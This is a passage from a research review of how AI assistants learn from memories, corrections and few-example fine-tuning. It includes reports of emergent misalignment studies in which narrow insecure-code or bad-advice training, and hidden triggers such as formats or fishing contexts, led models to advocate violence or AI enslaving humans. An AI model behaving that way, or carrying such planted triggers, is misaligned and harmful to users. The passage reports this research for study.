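| Full history | 23 → 67 | 45 → 45 | 42 → 41 |
| Procedures | 35 → 64 | 44 → 45 | 39 → 42 |
| Mixture | 28 → 60 | 48 → 40 | 41 → 45 |
| No memory | 42 | 47 | 44 |

On ThinkingBox, repairing the full history turned 46 failures into successes and two successes into failures, a net gain of 44. The gain over no memory was only 25, because the failed record led to fewer successes than no memory did. Of the 46 tasks that improved, 22 had also succeeded with no memory, so the repair only undid the harm the failed record had caused. The other 24 succeeded only with the repaired record.

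The full history seemed to benefit most from repair, but mainly because its failed version was so poor. Once repaired, it led to only three more successes than the list of procedures, too few to show that it was the better memory.

Neither version of APEX showed a comparable gain. With the full history as text, repair turned ten failures into successes and ten successes into failures. Many of these changes could be due to chance, because each condition ran only once per task. Even with no memory, the results for 17 of the 100 tasks differed between the two versions of the test.

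#### A procedure that still applied

The two benchmarks may differ because of what the corrections were about. ThinkingBox requires the agent to open a ticket, do the work and then close the ticket, whatever it decides about the customer. In one pair of requests, the first customer asked for reinstatement eight days after a cancellation, within the 30-day limit, and the second asked after 35 days. Copying the first decision would have been wrong, and the agent refused the second request with or without the repaired memory. The repair taught it to handle the ticket in the right order.

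This lesson was useful in many other tasks. With the full history, violations of the ticket procedure fell from 55 to 2. Of the 54 tasks that no longer violated it, 37 passed and 17 still failed for other reasons.

Sometimes the agent also needed an example of the procedure. In two ThinkingBox tasks, a summary told the agent to set the ticket's type to "task", but the agent did so only when the memory also included the actions from the successful attempt. The coding agents that repeated a rule in their plan and then broke it failed in a similar way.

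#### A choice that no longer applied

One APEX pair involved valuing a company by discounting, which reduces future money to what it is worth today. An amount V that arrives in t years has a present value of

V / (1 + r)^t

where r is the yearly discount rate. Full-year discounting treated the last amount in this valuation as arriving after six years. Mid-year discounting assumes that money arrives halfway through each year, which here means after 5.5 years. At a rate of 10%, chosen here for illustration, 100 is worth 56.4 today under the full-year method and 59.2 under the mid-year method.

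The accepted solution to the first task used the full-year method, and the memory described this as approved by the user. The next request explicitly asked for the mid-year method. The agent calculated the result both ways, then delivered the full-year version. Its two final figures were 40.45 and 44.83 instead of 41.62 and 46.22, both about 3% too low, and the answer earned no credit.

The agent had read the request and could do the calculation. It failed because it treated the user's approval of a choice in one valuation as a lasting preference, which it let override the instructions for another task. Across the two versions of APEX, all eight runs with no memory or a failed record succeeded, while all six with a repaired record failed. Zhang and Lin did not try the same memory without the words "approved by the user", so it is uncertain whether those words caused the agent to treat the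 approval as lasting.

Repairing a record could also teach the agent a narrower scope. In another APEX task, an agent with a failed record combined three sets of product data into 4,900 rows, although the request called for only one. With the repaired record, it used the right 2,500 rows and got the right answer. An agent can't learn from approval alone which parts of a solution to reuse. It has to compare them with the new request. Zhang and Lin suggest storing the conditions that justified each choice so that the agent can make this comparison, but they have not yet tested the idea.

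They chose these examples after seeing the results, so the examples explain individual outcomes better than the overall difference between ThinkingBox and APEX. The evidence for the ThinkingBox gain is also weaker when related tasks are grouped, because the 100 pairs came from only 15 groups. The simulated user on ThinkingBox could see the agent's actions and how its result differed from the correct one, which is more than most people know when they correct an assistant.

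### Stored remarks that spread too far

A saved remark can affect unrelated work. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) compares agents that saved a user's claim with agents that left it in the first chat. On later tasks in a different domain, agents that had saved the claim failed 43.4% of the time, compared with 17.8% for those that had not.

Shared words can be enough to bring up the wrong memory. *PersistBench* (2026) includes a user who nearly drowned while diving and now fears deep water. A question about documentaries on deep-sea exploration triggered this memory because both contained the word "deep", although watching a film doesn't involve going into the sea.

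The consequences can be more serious when the agent acts on the user's behalf. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, studied the settings that agents choose when they operate other software. In one scenario, the stored memories describe the user's habit of skimming novels, and the agent has to merge a large product catalogue. The agent might select "quick" validation instead of "comprehensive" because of that habit, even though the user's reading habits don't make quick validation suitable for the catalogue.

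Across 105 such scenarios, memories of this kind worsened between 38% and 83% of the critical settings, depending on which of eight models was acting. Neutral memories worsened 5% to 12%. The researchers had repeatedly revised the scenarios to make this effect as large as possible, so the figures show how badly agents can go wrong but don't measure how often this happens in ordinary use.

Overlapping words explained only part of the effect. When the researchers replaced the memories with ones from other scenarios that shared no words with the request or the settings, 85% of the effect remained for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41% for GPT-5.4. In an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, the memories changed the internal activity in the same direction as an explicit instruction to be hasty or frugal. Pushing the activity in the opposite direction restored the right setting in 49 of 66 cases. The model apparently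 treated a remark about the user's private life as an instruction for everything it did.

Memory systems can make this mistake more likely. Dabas and colleagues tested three and found that they often removed the personal context from a remark and stored the rest as a general instruction. The agent then could not tell that the preference was about novels.

They also tested two defences. A prompt that told GPT-5.4 to judge each memory's relevance and ignore the irrelevant ones reduced the share of worsened settings from 50% to 33%, still far above the 7% for neutral memories. A separate filter removed every harmful memory from their own scenarios, where the remarks were clearly unrelated to the tasks. On 50 harder cases adapted from PersistBench, it kept only 61.0% of the relevant memories and let through 10.3% of the irrelevant ones. One relevant memory was that the user follows the ethics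 of the philosopher Peter Singer. It matters when planning a meal because it suggests that the user is vegetarian, but a filter has to make that inference to recognise the memory's relevance.

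## Training a model on a handful of examples

A stored correction works only if the memory system finds it and the model follows it. Fine-tuning removes the need to find it, because the new behaviour no longer depends on a note in the prompt. But developers usually fine-tune on hundreds or thousands of examples, and one person rarely makes more than a few corrections. What a model can learn from so few examples depends largely on what it could already do.

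### Selecting and teaching

Training can select behaviour that a model can already produce, or it can teach the model something it lacks. Any current model can write an email without emojis, so a user's three corrected drafts only have to select that style. Suppose instead that the user's company files expenses under private codes, and the user corrects three of them. The model now has three correct codes, but it cannot learn the rest from those corrections or from its earlier training.

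Selecting a behaviour that a model already has takes much less information than teaching it a new one. A few yes-or-no verdicts may be enough for selection, but they can't teach the model a code book with 1,000 entries. The selected behaviour can be as small as a choice of word or, on one account, as large as a persona, meaning a coherent character that the model can take on.

A common claim is that training on a few examples mostly selects among abilities a model already has. Testing this requires measuring what the model could do before training, and researchers often use pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. A model that solves a problem in 5% of attempts has a pass@1 of 5% but a pass@64 of 96%. If training raises its success rate to 90%, the training has made an existing ability reliable. The claim would be weakened if a model failed every one of a very large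 number of attempts, saw a few examples, and then regularly solved new cases whose answers the examples didn't give away. It would also be weakened if a few examples helped as much with unfamiliar tasks as with familiar ones.

The idea of fine-tuning a model on few examples became prominent in 2023, when Zhou, Liu and colleagues published *LIMA*. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and replies, without reinforcement learning, and it followed instructions well. They proposed that a model gets almost all its knowledge and abilities from its original training, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it which style and format to use with people. Their examples were few by the standards of the time, but they were deliberately varied. One user's corrections are often few and cover only a narrow range of cases.

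### One problem and a million attempts

Two years later, Wang, Yang and colleagues reduced the number to one in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025). They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small maths model, by having it attempt the same problem repeatedly and rewarding right answers. Its accuracy on MATH500, a test of 500 maths problems, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same score as training on 1,209 problems gave.

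One of the most effective problems asks how fast the wind must blow to exert a certain pressure on a sail. The model could nearly solve it before training. It gave 12.7, which is correct to one decimal place, in 57.8% of its answers, but the reward required the less accurate 12.8.

In one set of runs, training on this problem brought the model to 74.8% on MATH500. When the researchers replaced the correct answer with a wrong one, 929725, the model still reached 64.4%. It could rarely have earned a reward for giving that answer, but the training also included a term that encourages varied output, and that term alone brought the model to 63.4%. So nearly three quarters of the improvement didn't depend on the right answer. Because the term contains no information about the answer, it can't have taught the model mathematics. Part of the gain came from fixing the format of the model's replies,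 since the untrained model sometimes gave no final answer.

Training on one example can still involve many attempts. The model wrote 1,024 solutions to the sail problem at every step and began to overfit only after about 1,400 steps, or 1.4 million attempts. By then its written reasoning on that problem had turned into multilingual gibberish, but its answers to test problems were still readable and accurate. A correction such as "too casual" can't be used for this much training unless something can score each new attempt in the user's place.

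*Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether one example would be enough for other models and tasks. The tasks were maths, the logic puzzles in SynLogic, and the Operation section of KOR-Bench, a reasoning test designed to depend little on prior knowledge. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model and test | Before training | One selected example | Full dataset |
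|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 40.8 | 65.2 | 71.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Operation | 27.2 | 69.2 | 82.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SynLogic | 1.5 | 0.8 | 42.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH500 | 32.5 | 30.3 | 38.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Operation | 60.4 | 69.2 | 76.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SynLogic | 0.8 | 0.8 | 21.0 |

Training on one example helped where the model's pass@k was already high. On SynLogic, it helped neither model, while the full dataset produced large gains. The selection claim predicts this pattern.

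Another possible explanation is that the maths test was in Qwen's original training data. Given the first 60% of a MATH500 question, Qwen completed the rest word for word 21.2% of the time. But it never did this with Operation questions, and one example also helped on those questions, so memorisation can't be the whole explanation.

The training method favours abilities that a model already has. It compares the reward for each attempt with the average for a group of attempts at the same problem, then makes the above-average ones more likely. If every attempt fails, none is above average and the model learns nothing from the group. A rare success is enough for learning to start. At first, Qwen solved one SynLogic puzzle in only 1 of 16 attempts, but within a few dozen training steps it solved that puzzle most of the time. It also improved on other puzzles of the same type, but not on puzzles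 of other types.

*One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on a single maths problem also improved a model's reasoning in physics, chemistry and biology. This result still fits the selection claim if the model already knew the relevant science and the training changed how it worked through problems.

### Turning an instruction into a habit

A more recent experiment, *AbstentionOPSD* (Li and Gu, 2026), is closer to how people correct models because it begins with a stated rule. Li and Gu wanted models to stop inventing answers to questions that lack necessary information. Their only training example is a question about the cost of a payphone call, with the initial rate left out.

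The researchers used two copies of the same model. They told one copy to answer the question if it was answerable and otherwise to abstain. The other received only the question and wrote 32 answers. Training then moved the second copy's probabilities for each next word towards those of the first. After ten rounds, the researchers tested the second copy without the instruction on 744 questions about maths, history and science.

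| Qwen3-4B | All questions | Unanswerable questions | Answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 66.9% | 47.0% | 90.6% |
| With the instruction in the prompt | 81.9% | 74.8% | 90.3% |
| Trained on 1,120 problems | 82.8% | 76.7% | 90.0% |
| Trained on the payphone problem | 86.6% | 86.1% | 87.1% |

The training almost had to be selecting something the model could already do, since the instructed copy had no facts or skills that the other copy lacked. It still worked only if the example brought out the difference between the two copies. When Li and Gu put the missing rate back into the payphone problem, training on it produced no gain. Training on two other problems also failed, because the instruction hardly changed how the model answered them.

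The trained model overgeneralized slightly, wrongly abstaining on 3.2% of answerable questions, which the original model never did. A smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, reached 80.4% overall after four rounds but fell to 73.1% after ten, below the 75.5% it achieved with the instruction in its prompt. A developer can't easily tell from one example when to stop training, so they would need separate test questions.

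### Where selecting ends

The boundary between selecting and teaching is less clear when training uses thousands of examples. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared a base model with a version trained by reinforcement learning on a large set of maths problems. They let the base model write solutions but substituted the trained model's choice wherever the two preferred different next words or word fragments. These substitutions occurred at about 4% of positions and recovered 90.5% of the gain from training. Making the base model start its solutions with "Alright" recovered 35% on its own.

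So the base model could generate most of a solution once something else made a few of the choices, but those choices were not always the ones the model found most probable. Making its most probable answers even more probable did not consistently improve results on the hard problems. If training selects among options the model already had, it sometimes selects less probable ones.

In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) looked for changes inside a small model during similar training. They planted mistakes in worked solutions and trained simple classifiers to detect them from the model's internal activity. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the classifiers scored between 0.80 and 0.84 at all 13 stages. The model got better at solving problems, but its internal representation of mistakes did not become clearer.

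In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, by contrast, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that making each step more reliable can give a model an ability it effectively lacked. If a task takes five steps and the model gets each right 30% of the time, it completes the task about 0.2% of the time (0.3⁵). If it gets each step right 70% of the time, it completes the task about 17% of the time (0.7⁵). They trained models only on single operations in unfamiliar algebraic systems and found that the models could then solve multi-step problems they couldn't solve before.

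They count an ability as missing if a model fails in all of 128 attempts. This is a fairly weak test, because a model that succeeds 0.2% of the time would still fail all 128 about three-quarters of the time. Their training sets also contained 3,200 examples for each system, so the result doesn't show that a handful could do the same. Practice on easy problems also doesn't always carry over to hard ones. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) describes problems on which a model's reasoning stayed poor even after it had learned the easier ones.

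### Why a few answers can fit a new user

Selection suits preferences well because many people's tastes differ in similar ways, such as how formal or detailed they want replies to be. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) first learn these differences from many users. They then only have to estimate how much each difference matters to a new user.

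Their method gives a user's reward for reply y to request x as a weighted sum:

r(x, y) = λ₁φ₁(x, y) + λ₂φ₂(x, y) + … + λₙφₙ(x, y)

Each φ is a component shared by all users, which scores a reply on some quality. Each λ is the weight that this user gives to that quality. These few numbers are separate from the weights of the language model. The probability that the user prefers reply A to reply B depends on the difference in reward:

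P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

If the rewards are equal, the probability is 50%. If A's reward is higher by 2, it is 88%.

Suppose there are two components, formality and brevity, and a user compares three pairs of email drafts. The table shows how much higher draft A scores than draft B.

| Pair | Formality | Brevity | The user prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | 0 | A |
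| 2 | +1 | −1 | A |
| 3 | 0 | +1 | A |

The differences in reward are λ₁ for the first pair, λ₁ − λ₂ for the second and λ₂ for the third. To estimate the weights, the method finds the values that maximise

log σ(λ₁) + log σ(λ₁ − λ₂) + log σ(λ₂) − ½(λ₁² + λ₂²)

The first three terms favour weights that make the user's choices probable. The last term penalises large weights and acts as a prior. Without it, the estimates would grow indefinitely, because these three choices become more probable as the weights increase. The best values are about 0.69 for formality and 0.11 for brevity.

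The user now needs a first email to a director. One draft scores 2 higher on formality than the other but 1 lower on brevity. The difference in reward is 2 × 0.69 − 0.11 = 1.27, so the method predicts a 78% chance that the user will prefer the more formal draft. It can make this prediction even though the user has never judged an email to a director, because the formality component already applies to all kinds of email.

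Shenfeld and colleagues find the components from data in which many people have judged the same pairs of replies. They arrange the judgements in a grid, with a row for each person and a column for each pair, and look for a few components whose weighted sums reproduce it. In one test, using more than six components added little benefit. The underlying reward model had about half a billion parameters, but only about six more numbers had to be estimated for each new user.

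### Results with fewer than twenty answers

In tests with simulated users, another language model judged whether each user would prefer the personalised replies to the originals. It chose the personalised reply 77% of the time after five answers from a user, 83% after ten and 85% after twenty. With fewer than ten answers, the method also predicted users' choices clearly better than a single reward model for everyone did.

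A separate reward model for each user did poorly and needed about 25 times as much data to match the shared components. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) attributes this kind of failure to overfitting, in which a model fits a user's few choices but predicts the next one badly.

The simulations suited the method because the researchers gave each simulated user two traits from a list of seven pairs of opposites, such as concise or verbose. Real preferences may not divide up so neatly. In a test with 28 volunteers, the method learned from 15 comparisons, and the volunteers then preferred its personalised replies to ordinary GPT-4o replies 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57.4% to 76.6%). The method had this modest but real advantage even though its components came entirely from simulated users.

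Two methods from 2026 are designed to learn more from the same few answers. Cai and colleagues keep the weighted sum but learn a better starting point for a new user's weights. During training, they repeatedly adjust the starting weights to fit a few of one person's choices and check the result on that person's other choices. They then move the starting point so that the next adjustment will work better.

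*PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) also uses replies that nobody has judged. The system first learns from a user's few labelled comparisons. It then predicts which unlabelled replies the user would like or dislike, keeps the confident predictions and trains on them as if they were the user's own labels.

The scores must be comparable across requests. A reward model might give two replies to one request 101 and 100, and two replies to another request 1 and 0. Both pairs are in the right order, but the rejected reply to the first request scores far above the preferred reply to the second. The system therefore pushes the average of each pair towards zero, which would turn both pairs into 0.5 and −0.5.

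Xu and colleagues compared the methods on users who were not in the training data. The table shows how often each method predicted which of two replies the user preferred.

| Benchmark | Users | General reward model | One model trained on all users' choices | Cai and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM | Simulated | 82.4% | 89.0% | 92.0% | 95.5% |
| HelpSteer2 | Simulated | 67.4% | 63.2% | 70.9% | 71.2% |
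| Reddit summaries | Real | 64.6% | 64.3% | 69.8% | 70.1% |
| Chatbot Arena | Real | 76.9% | 78.1% | 77.2% | 81.0% |

On Chatbot Arena, each new user supplied 12 comparisons. The best personalised method gained 4.1 points over the general reward model, but a single model trained on everyone's choices gained 1.2 points without personalisation. The 12 comparisons therefore helped, but much less than the results on PersonalLLM might suggest.

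### What the shared components leave out

A weighted sum can't represent a preference that none of its components measures. Suppose a user wants every email to end with "Onwards". If two drafts differ only in that word and every component scores them equally, they get the same reward whatever the user's weights are. The predicted probability that the user prefers the draft with "Onwards" stays at 50%, even after a hundred corrections. Adding components helps only if other users' choices reveal the right ones, and each new component adds another weight to estimate.

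The method can also get the scope of a preference wrong. If a user corrects emojis in emails to their boss, the method may give formality a high weight, which then applies to emails to friends as well. To treat the two kinds of email differently, it would need a component that specifically measured formality towards superiors. With only a few answers, the method can therefore identify a common preference quickly, but it may mistake an unusual preference for the nearest common one.

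### The same information in the prompt and in the weights

A model can draw different conclusions from the same information depending on whether it learns it through fine-tuning or reads it in the prompt. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 1.5 Flash invented facts either in its prompt or through fine-tuning. Some were about fictional celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, director of "A Journey Through Time". The training sentences put the name first, and the test gave the description and asked for the name.

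The model answered almost perfectly when its prompt contained all the sentences. After fine-tuning, its accuracy was close to zero because it always favored names it had learned to produce after a description. If a model learned corrections the same way, training it on "Dana wants no emojis" might teach it to leave out emojis when writing to Dana, but not to name her when asked who dislikes them.

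The difference was smaller in other tests. When the facts belonged to a larger system of categories and properties, the fine-tuned model answered some reversed questions correctly, perhaps because it could also work out the answer from related facts. Neither method did well on categories with only one fact in the data. In a preliminary test on a made-up mathematical procedure, in-context learning had its clearest advantage with few examples.

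Lampinen and colleagues also found a remedy. They had a model read the training data in its prompt and write rephrasings of it and inferences from it, then added these to the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning on the larger set often matched or beat in-context learning. The model could already draw the conclusions, but ordinary fine-tuning didn't build them into its weights.

Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) reached a different result in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, using artificial languages made of symbol strings that follow a grammar. They gave 18 open models the same sample strings, either through fine-tuning or in the prompt, and tested whether the models assigned higher probabilities to new grammatical strings than to strings with one error.

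Fine-tuning usually did better on the language in the examples. On languages with altered grammars, the two methods did about equally well, and both succeeded only when the grammar had changed very little. With few examples, the strings that were easy or difficult for the models were similar under both methods, but this similarity tended to decrease as the number of examples grew.

In the two studies, answering a reversed question requires a model to infer something from a fact, while recognising a grammatical string requires it to continue a pattern. A correction can require either. Fine-tuning may be effective for teaching a model how a user usually closes an email, but less effective for teaching it to work out what a stated rule implies for a case the rule doesn't mention. Ghosh and colleagues used models with at most 13 billion parameters and no instruction training, so these relative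 strengths may differ in the assistants people use.

### Learning from users every night

Most of these experiments train a model once, but an assistant that learned from its users would train repeatedly, and errors could accumulate. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, simulated this with Qwen3-0.6B, a model small enough to run on a phone. The model attempted 30 shopping tasks a day in an artificial online shop, and each night it trained on the attempts a judge had accepted. Each run lasted between two weeks and a year.

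With a judge that knew the true results, the model's score on separate test tasks rose from 13 to about 62 out of 100 within a week and stayed there. When the model judged its own work, its score reached 55 after a week but fell to 27 after two. Letting it read the user's reactions before judging didn't prevent the decline. In the year-long runs, the version that read reactions peaked at 52, fell to its starting level by day 14 and ended the year at 5.

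A few good lessons were sometimes enough to raise the model's score. In two of the experiments, seven of the eight runs that learned anything from users' reactions scored between 34 and 61 after only one to seven lessons. But the model had mainly learned to finish the purchase. With the fully informed judge, the share of tasks on which it bought something rose from 19% to 99%, while the products it bought matched the requests no better than before. This is another case of selection, since the model could already press the buy button but usually ran out of steps before reaching it.

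Learning from a few bad examples also damaged the assistant. Kongsilp trained a separate model to interpret users' reactions, and an early version mistook polite thanks for approval. When one simulated shopper thanked the assistant for trying and left without buying anything, the system saved the attempt as a success. Three of the five runs with this version collapsed after the first night. Across three versions of the interpreter model, seven runs learned from a failed attempt on the first night, and six of them ended at 3 or below.

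The final version accepted a reaction only if it contained a clear verdict on the result. Four of its five runs were between 53 and 60 on day 14 but fell to between 9 and 22 by day 60. The fifth learned from a failed attempt on the first night and stayed at 0 throughout. The four runs may have declined because they had too few lessons. The runs received about two a day, compared with about 20 for the fully informed judge. Kongsilp didn't test the informed judge with only two lessons a day, which would have helped settle the question. Bad lessons are an unlikely cause, because only 2% to 10% of the lessons in these four runs came from failed attempts.

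Users can also approve work they can't check. In a second setting, the assistant handled customer service requests, and the simulated customers couldn't see whether it had changed their bookings correctly. They often thanked it sincerely after it had failed. As a result, 80% of the accepted lessons were failures, and a larger model, Qwen3-1.7B, went from completing 23% of test tasks to completing 4%.

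Even when every lesson was correct, the larger model's overall score fell from 23% to 13%. Nearly three quarters of those lessons came from airline tasks, where the model succeeded most often. Its airline score rose from 28% to 35%, but its score on telecom tasks, which it never practised, fell from 32% to 10%. There were only three runs and the tests were small, but telecom scores also fell in all three runs of the smaller model.

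## When narrow training changes behaviour everywhere

Practice on airline tasks made one of Kongsilp's assistants worse at telecom tasks it never practised. This is spillover, a change in behaviour outside the kind of task the training covered. Spillover can also make a model harmful, as in emergent misalignment, where training or prompting a model on one narrow fault leads to broadly harmful behaviour. This resembles an extreme case of overgeneralisation, because the model takes a much wider lesson from its examples than anyone intended.

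Most of the evidence comes from thousands of examples of one kind, so it concerns narrow data and not a few corrections.

### Six thousand flawed programs

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe an effect they first reported in February 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with code. Each reply consisted only of code, and the code contained a security flaw that the user had not asked for and was not told about. In one example, the user asks for a function that copies a file, and the code copies it but also lets anyone on the computer read, change or run the copy.

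The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code for more than 80% of new coding tasks, as the researchers expected. They then asked it eight questions unrelated to code, such as how to make money quickly or what it would do as ruler of the world. The model suggested hiring a hitman when a user complained about her husband, and it said AIs should enslave humans when another user asked for its thoughts on AI.

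A separate model scored the answers for harm and filtered out incoherent ones. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, while the original never did. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. The effect also appeared in a model that had no chat or safety training, so such training can't be the only cause.

Training on bad advice has a similar effect. For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) wrote 6,000 questions in each of eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers to them. After training on bad advice about cars, the model suggested that someone who needed money rob a bank. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, and correct answers caused none.

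### The same code for a security class

Betley and colleagues compared the insecure-code model with three controls.

| What the user asked for in training | What the replies contained | Effect on unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary help with code | Code with a hidden flaw | Broad misalignment |
| Ordinary help with code | Secure code | No similar effect |
| Insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a security class | The same flawed code as in the first row | No similar effect |
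| Something harmful | Compliance with the request | No similar effect, although the model complied with more harmful requests |

The third row matters most for corrections. The model learned from the same replies as in the first row, but the user's request gave them an innocent purpose. Betley and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on the intent an example seems to imply, not only on its content.

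Bayes' rule shows why the request could make such a difference. Suppose a helpful assistant would slip an unrequested flaw into 1% of its programs and a malicious one would do so in 50%. Each flawed program then multiplies the odds that the assistant is malicious by 50. If the user asked for a flaw, both assistants would supply one, so the program doesn't change the odds.

In the *Peer Review File* that Nature published with the paper, one referee suggested instead that the words about a class might act as a strong, harmless cue that overrides whatever else the model learned, without the model perceiving any intent. The researchers replied with evidence that bad advice also causes misalignment, but that doesn't test the security-class control. The code's vocabulary is easier to rule out as a cause, because the code was the same in both conditions.

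*Conditional misalignment*, a later study by Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), suggests that the control data can also cause some misalignment. GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the security-class data again gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual questions. But when the questions were presented as material for a class, with a note that the purpose was legitimate, it gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time. With the same wording, a model trained on secure code stayed near zero, and GPT-4o trained on the security-class data reached only 0.3%.

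Neither explanation predicts this result for GPT-4.1. If the model had inferred an innocent purpose, it should have stayed harmless in both settings. If the classroom wording only suppressed bad behaviour, that wording should not have triggered it. GPT-4.1 seems to have learned something harmful from the requested flaws and linked it to the classroom wording. A stated purpose can therefore greatly reduce spillover without removing it, and the usual questions may not reveal what remains.

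### How many bad examples it takes

Wang and colleagues kept the dataset at 6,000 examples and replaced some of the bad answers with good ones. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers (1,500 examples) were wrong. For code, it appeared at 75% (4,500 examples). Internal activity associated with a toxic character had already increased when 5% of the examples were bad, although the model still passed the misalignment test.

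Dubiński and colleagues mixed the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. When 90% of the training data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of the usual questions. But the rate was 25.0% when it was asked to format its answer as Python code. Reducing the share of insecure code from 90% to 20% lowered that rate only to 22.3%, and some misalignment remained when the share was 5%.

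Dilution can thus teach a model when to misbehave instead of teaching it not to. The researchers showed this more directly with a dataset in which 20% of the recipes were for fish and contained a poisonous ingredient, while the rest were safe and contained no fish. After training on it, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. But when the user was bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

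Stopping training early also limits how many examples a model sees. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on 5,400 code examples in batches of 128. They compared each model with a copy trained on secure code and repeated the training with a second random seed. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became significantly more misaligned with both seeds.

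DeepSeek-V3.1 showed no significant misalignment by step 8, after 1,024 examples, although it had already learned at least 93% of the insecure-coding task. Other models that eventually became misaligned were still safe after 1,536 to 4,608 examples. These figures come from partway through longer runs, so they don't show the effect of training a model repeatedly on a set of 1,000 examples.

Betley and colleagues had been less optimistic about stopping early. In the smaller Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, signs of misalignment also appeared after the model had begun to learn the task, but its coding kept changing as the misalignment grew. How well stopping early can separate learning the task from becoming misaligned probably depends on the model and the training settings.

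The choice of bad examples matters as well as the number. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that removing 20% of the bad examples could lower the misalignment rate by 5 percentage points or raise it by 10, depending on which ones the researchers removed. Some bad examples apparently limit misalignment, perhaps because they make the fault look more specific.

All these experiments used far more data than one person's corrections provide. The 1,500 wrong health answers that caused mild misalignment are 500 times as many examples as three corrected emails. Those answers were also deliberately harmful, whereas most corrections aim to remove a fault.

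### A handful of examples in the prompt

The number of examples in a prompt is much closer to the number of corrections a user might make. In the original experiments, putting insecure code in the prompt did not reproduce the effect. Afonin and colleagues later found the effect with other kinds of examples. According to Schreiber and Goldstein's summary of those results, bad medical and security advice in the prompt led to misaligned answers 2% to 17% of the time, but insecure code again had no effect.

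Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) then showed in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* that how the examples are presented can decide the outcome. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight pieces of reckless advice about money or extreme sports, followed by an unrelated question. One version of the prompt presented the advice as an assistant's earlier answers and left a space for the next one, while the other presented it as excerpts from documents.

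The misalignment rate was below 1% when the model was trained on the documents and about 30 percentage points higher when it was trained on the assistant's answers. The difference remained when the researchers removed every question related to money, danger, medicine or crime. For example, one user felt isolated after moving abroad and asked for help. The model trained on the advice as an assistant's answers recommended cutting off all contact with friends and family at home, while the model trained on it as excerpts suggested learning a few phrases of the language.

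The researchers also varied the number of examples. The table shows the percentage of coherent answers that were misaligned when the examples appeared as an assistant's answers.

| Examples in the prompt | Reckless financial advice | False beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40.6% | 3.3% |
| 4 | 39.7% | 16.1% |
| 8 | 39.7% | 14.3% |
| 16 | 27.4% | 17.2% |
| 32 | 9.4% | 15.6% |
| 64 | 7.8% | 12.7% |

Two examples of bad financial advice were enough to change the model's answers to unrelated questions, and more examples did not strengthen the effect. The model refused more often as the prompts grew longer. But this test used only one set of examples for each topic, so the particular examples the researchers added could also have caused the decline in the effect.

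Grok 4.1 showed a smaller effect, with a rate of 10.9% for financial advice. A brief test of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 found no effect, but it used only 16 questions and could have missed a rare one.

Further tests on Gemini are more directly relevant to corrections. When the prompt labelled the same financial advice as examples of what not to do, none of the 128 answers was misaligned. With an instruction to continue in the style of the advice, the rate of misaligned answers rose to 52.3% when the advice was presented as a log of an assistant's answers and 68.0% when presented as documents. Safe advice with the same instruction produced no misaligned answers. The high rates may partly reflect the model following the instruction.

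A correction also labels an output as wrong, so it should be closer to the harmless case. Faults that nobody corrects stay in the conversation as apparently acceptable behaviour, but they may also rarely lead to misaligned answers. When Liu and colleagues put the bad advice into real conversation histories without asking the model to continue in that style, at most 4.8% of the answers were misaligned.

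### Lessons from harmless-looking data

Training data can cause spillover even if no single example is harmful. Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o on 14,927 number sequences that GPT-4o had written when instructed to be evil. They removed the instruction from the training data, but the sequences often contained numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers, especially when a question had the same format as the training data. Fine-tuning on sequences that GPT-4o wrote without the instruction had almost no such effect.

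A December 2025 study of "weird generalization" used far fewer examples. Its dataset has 90 questions whose answers match Adolf Hitler's biography, such as Wagner for his favourite composer. Each question asks for the answer in an unusual format, and the researchers mixed in 3,000 ordinary examples. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on this data for seven passes. With the unusual format, the model said its name was "Hitler" 31% of the time it was asked and gave misaligned answers to 11% of the usual test questions, but it behaved normally without the format.

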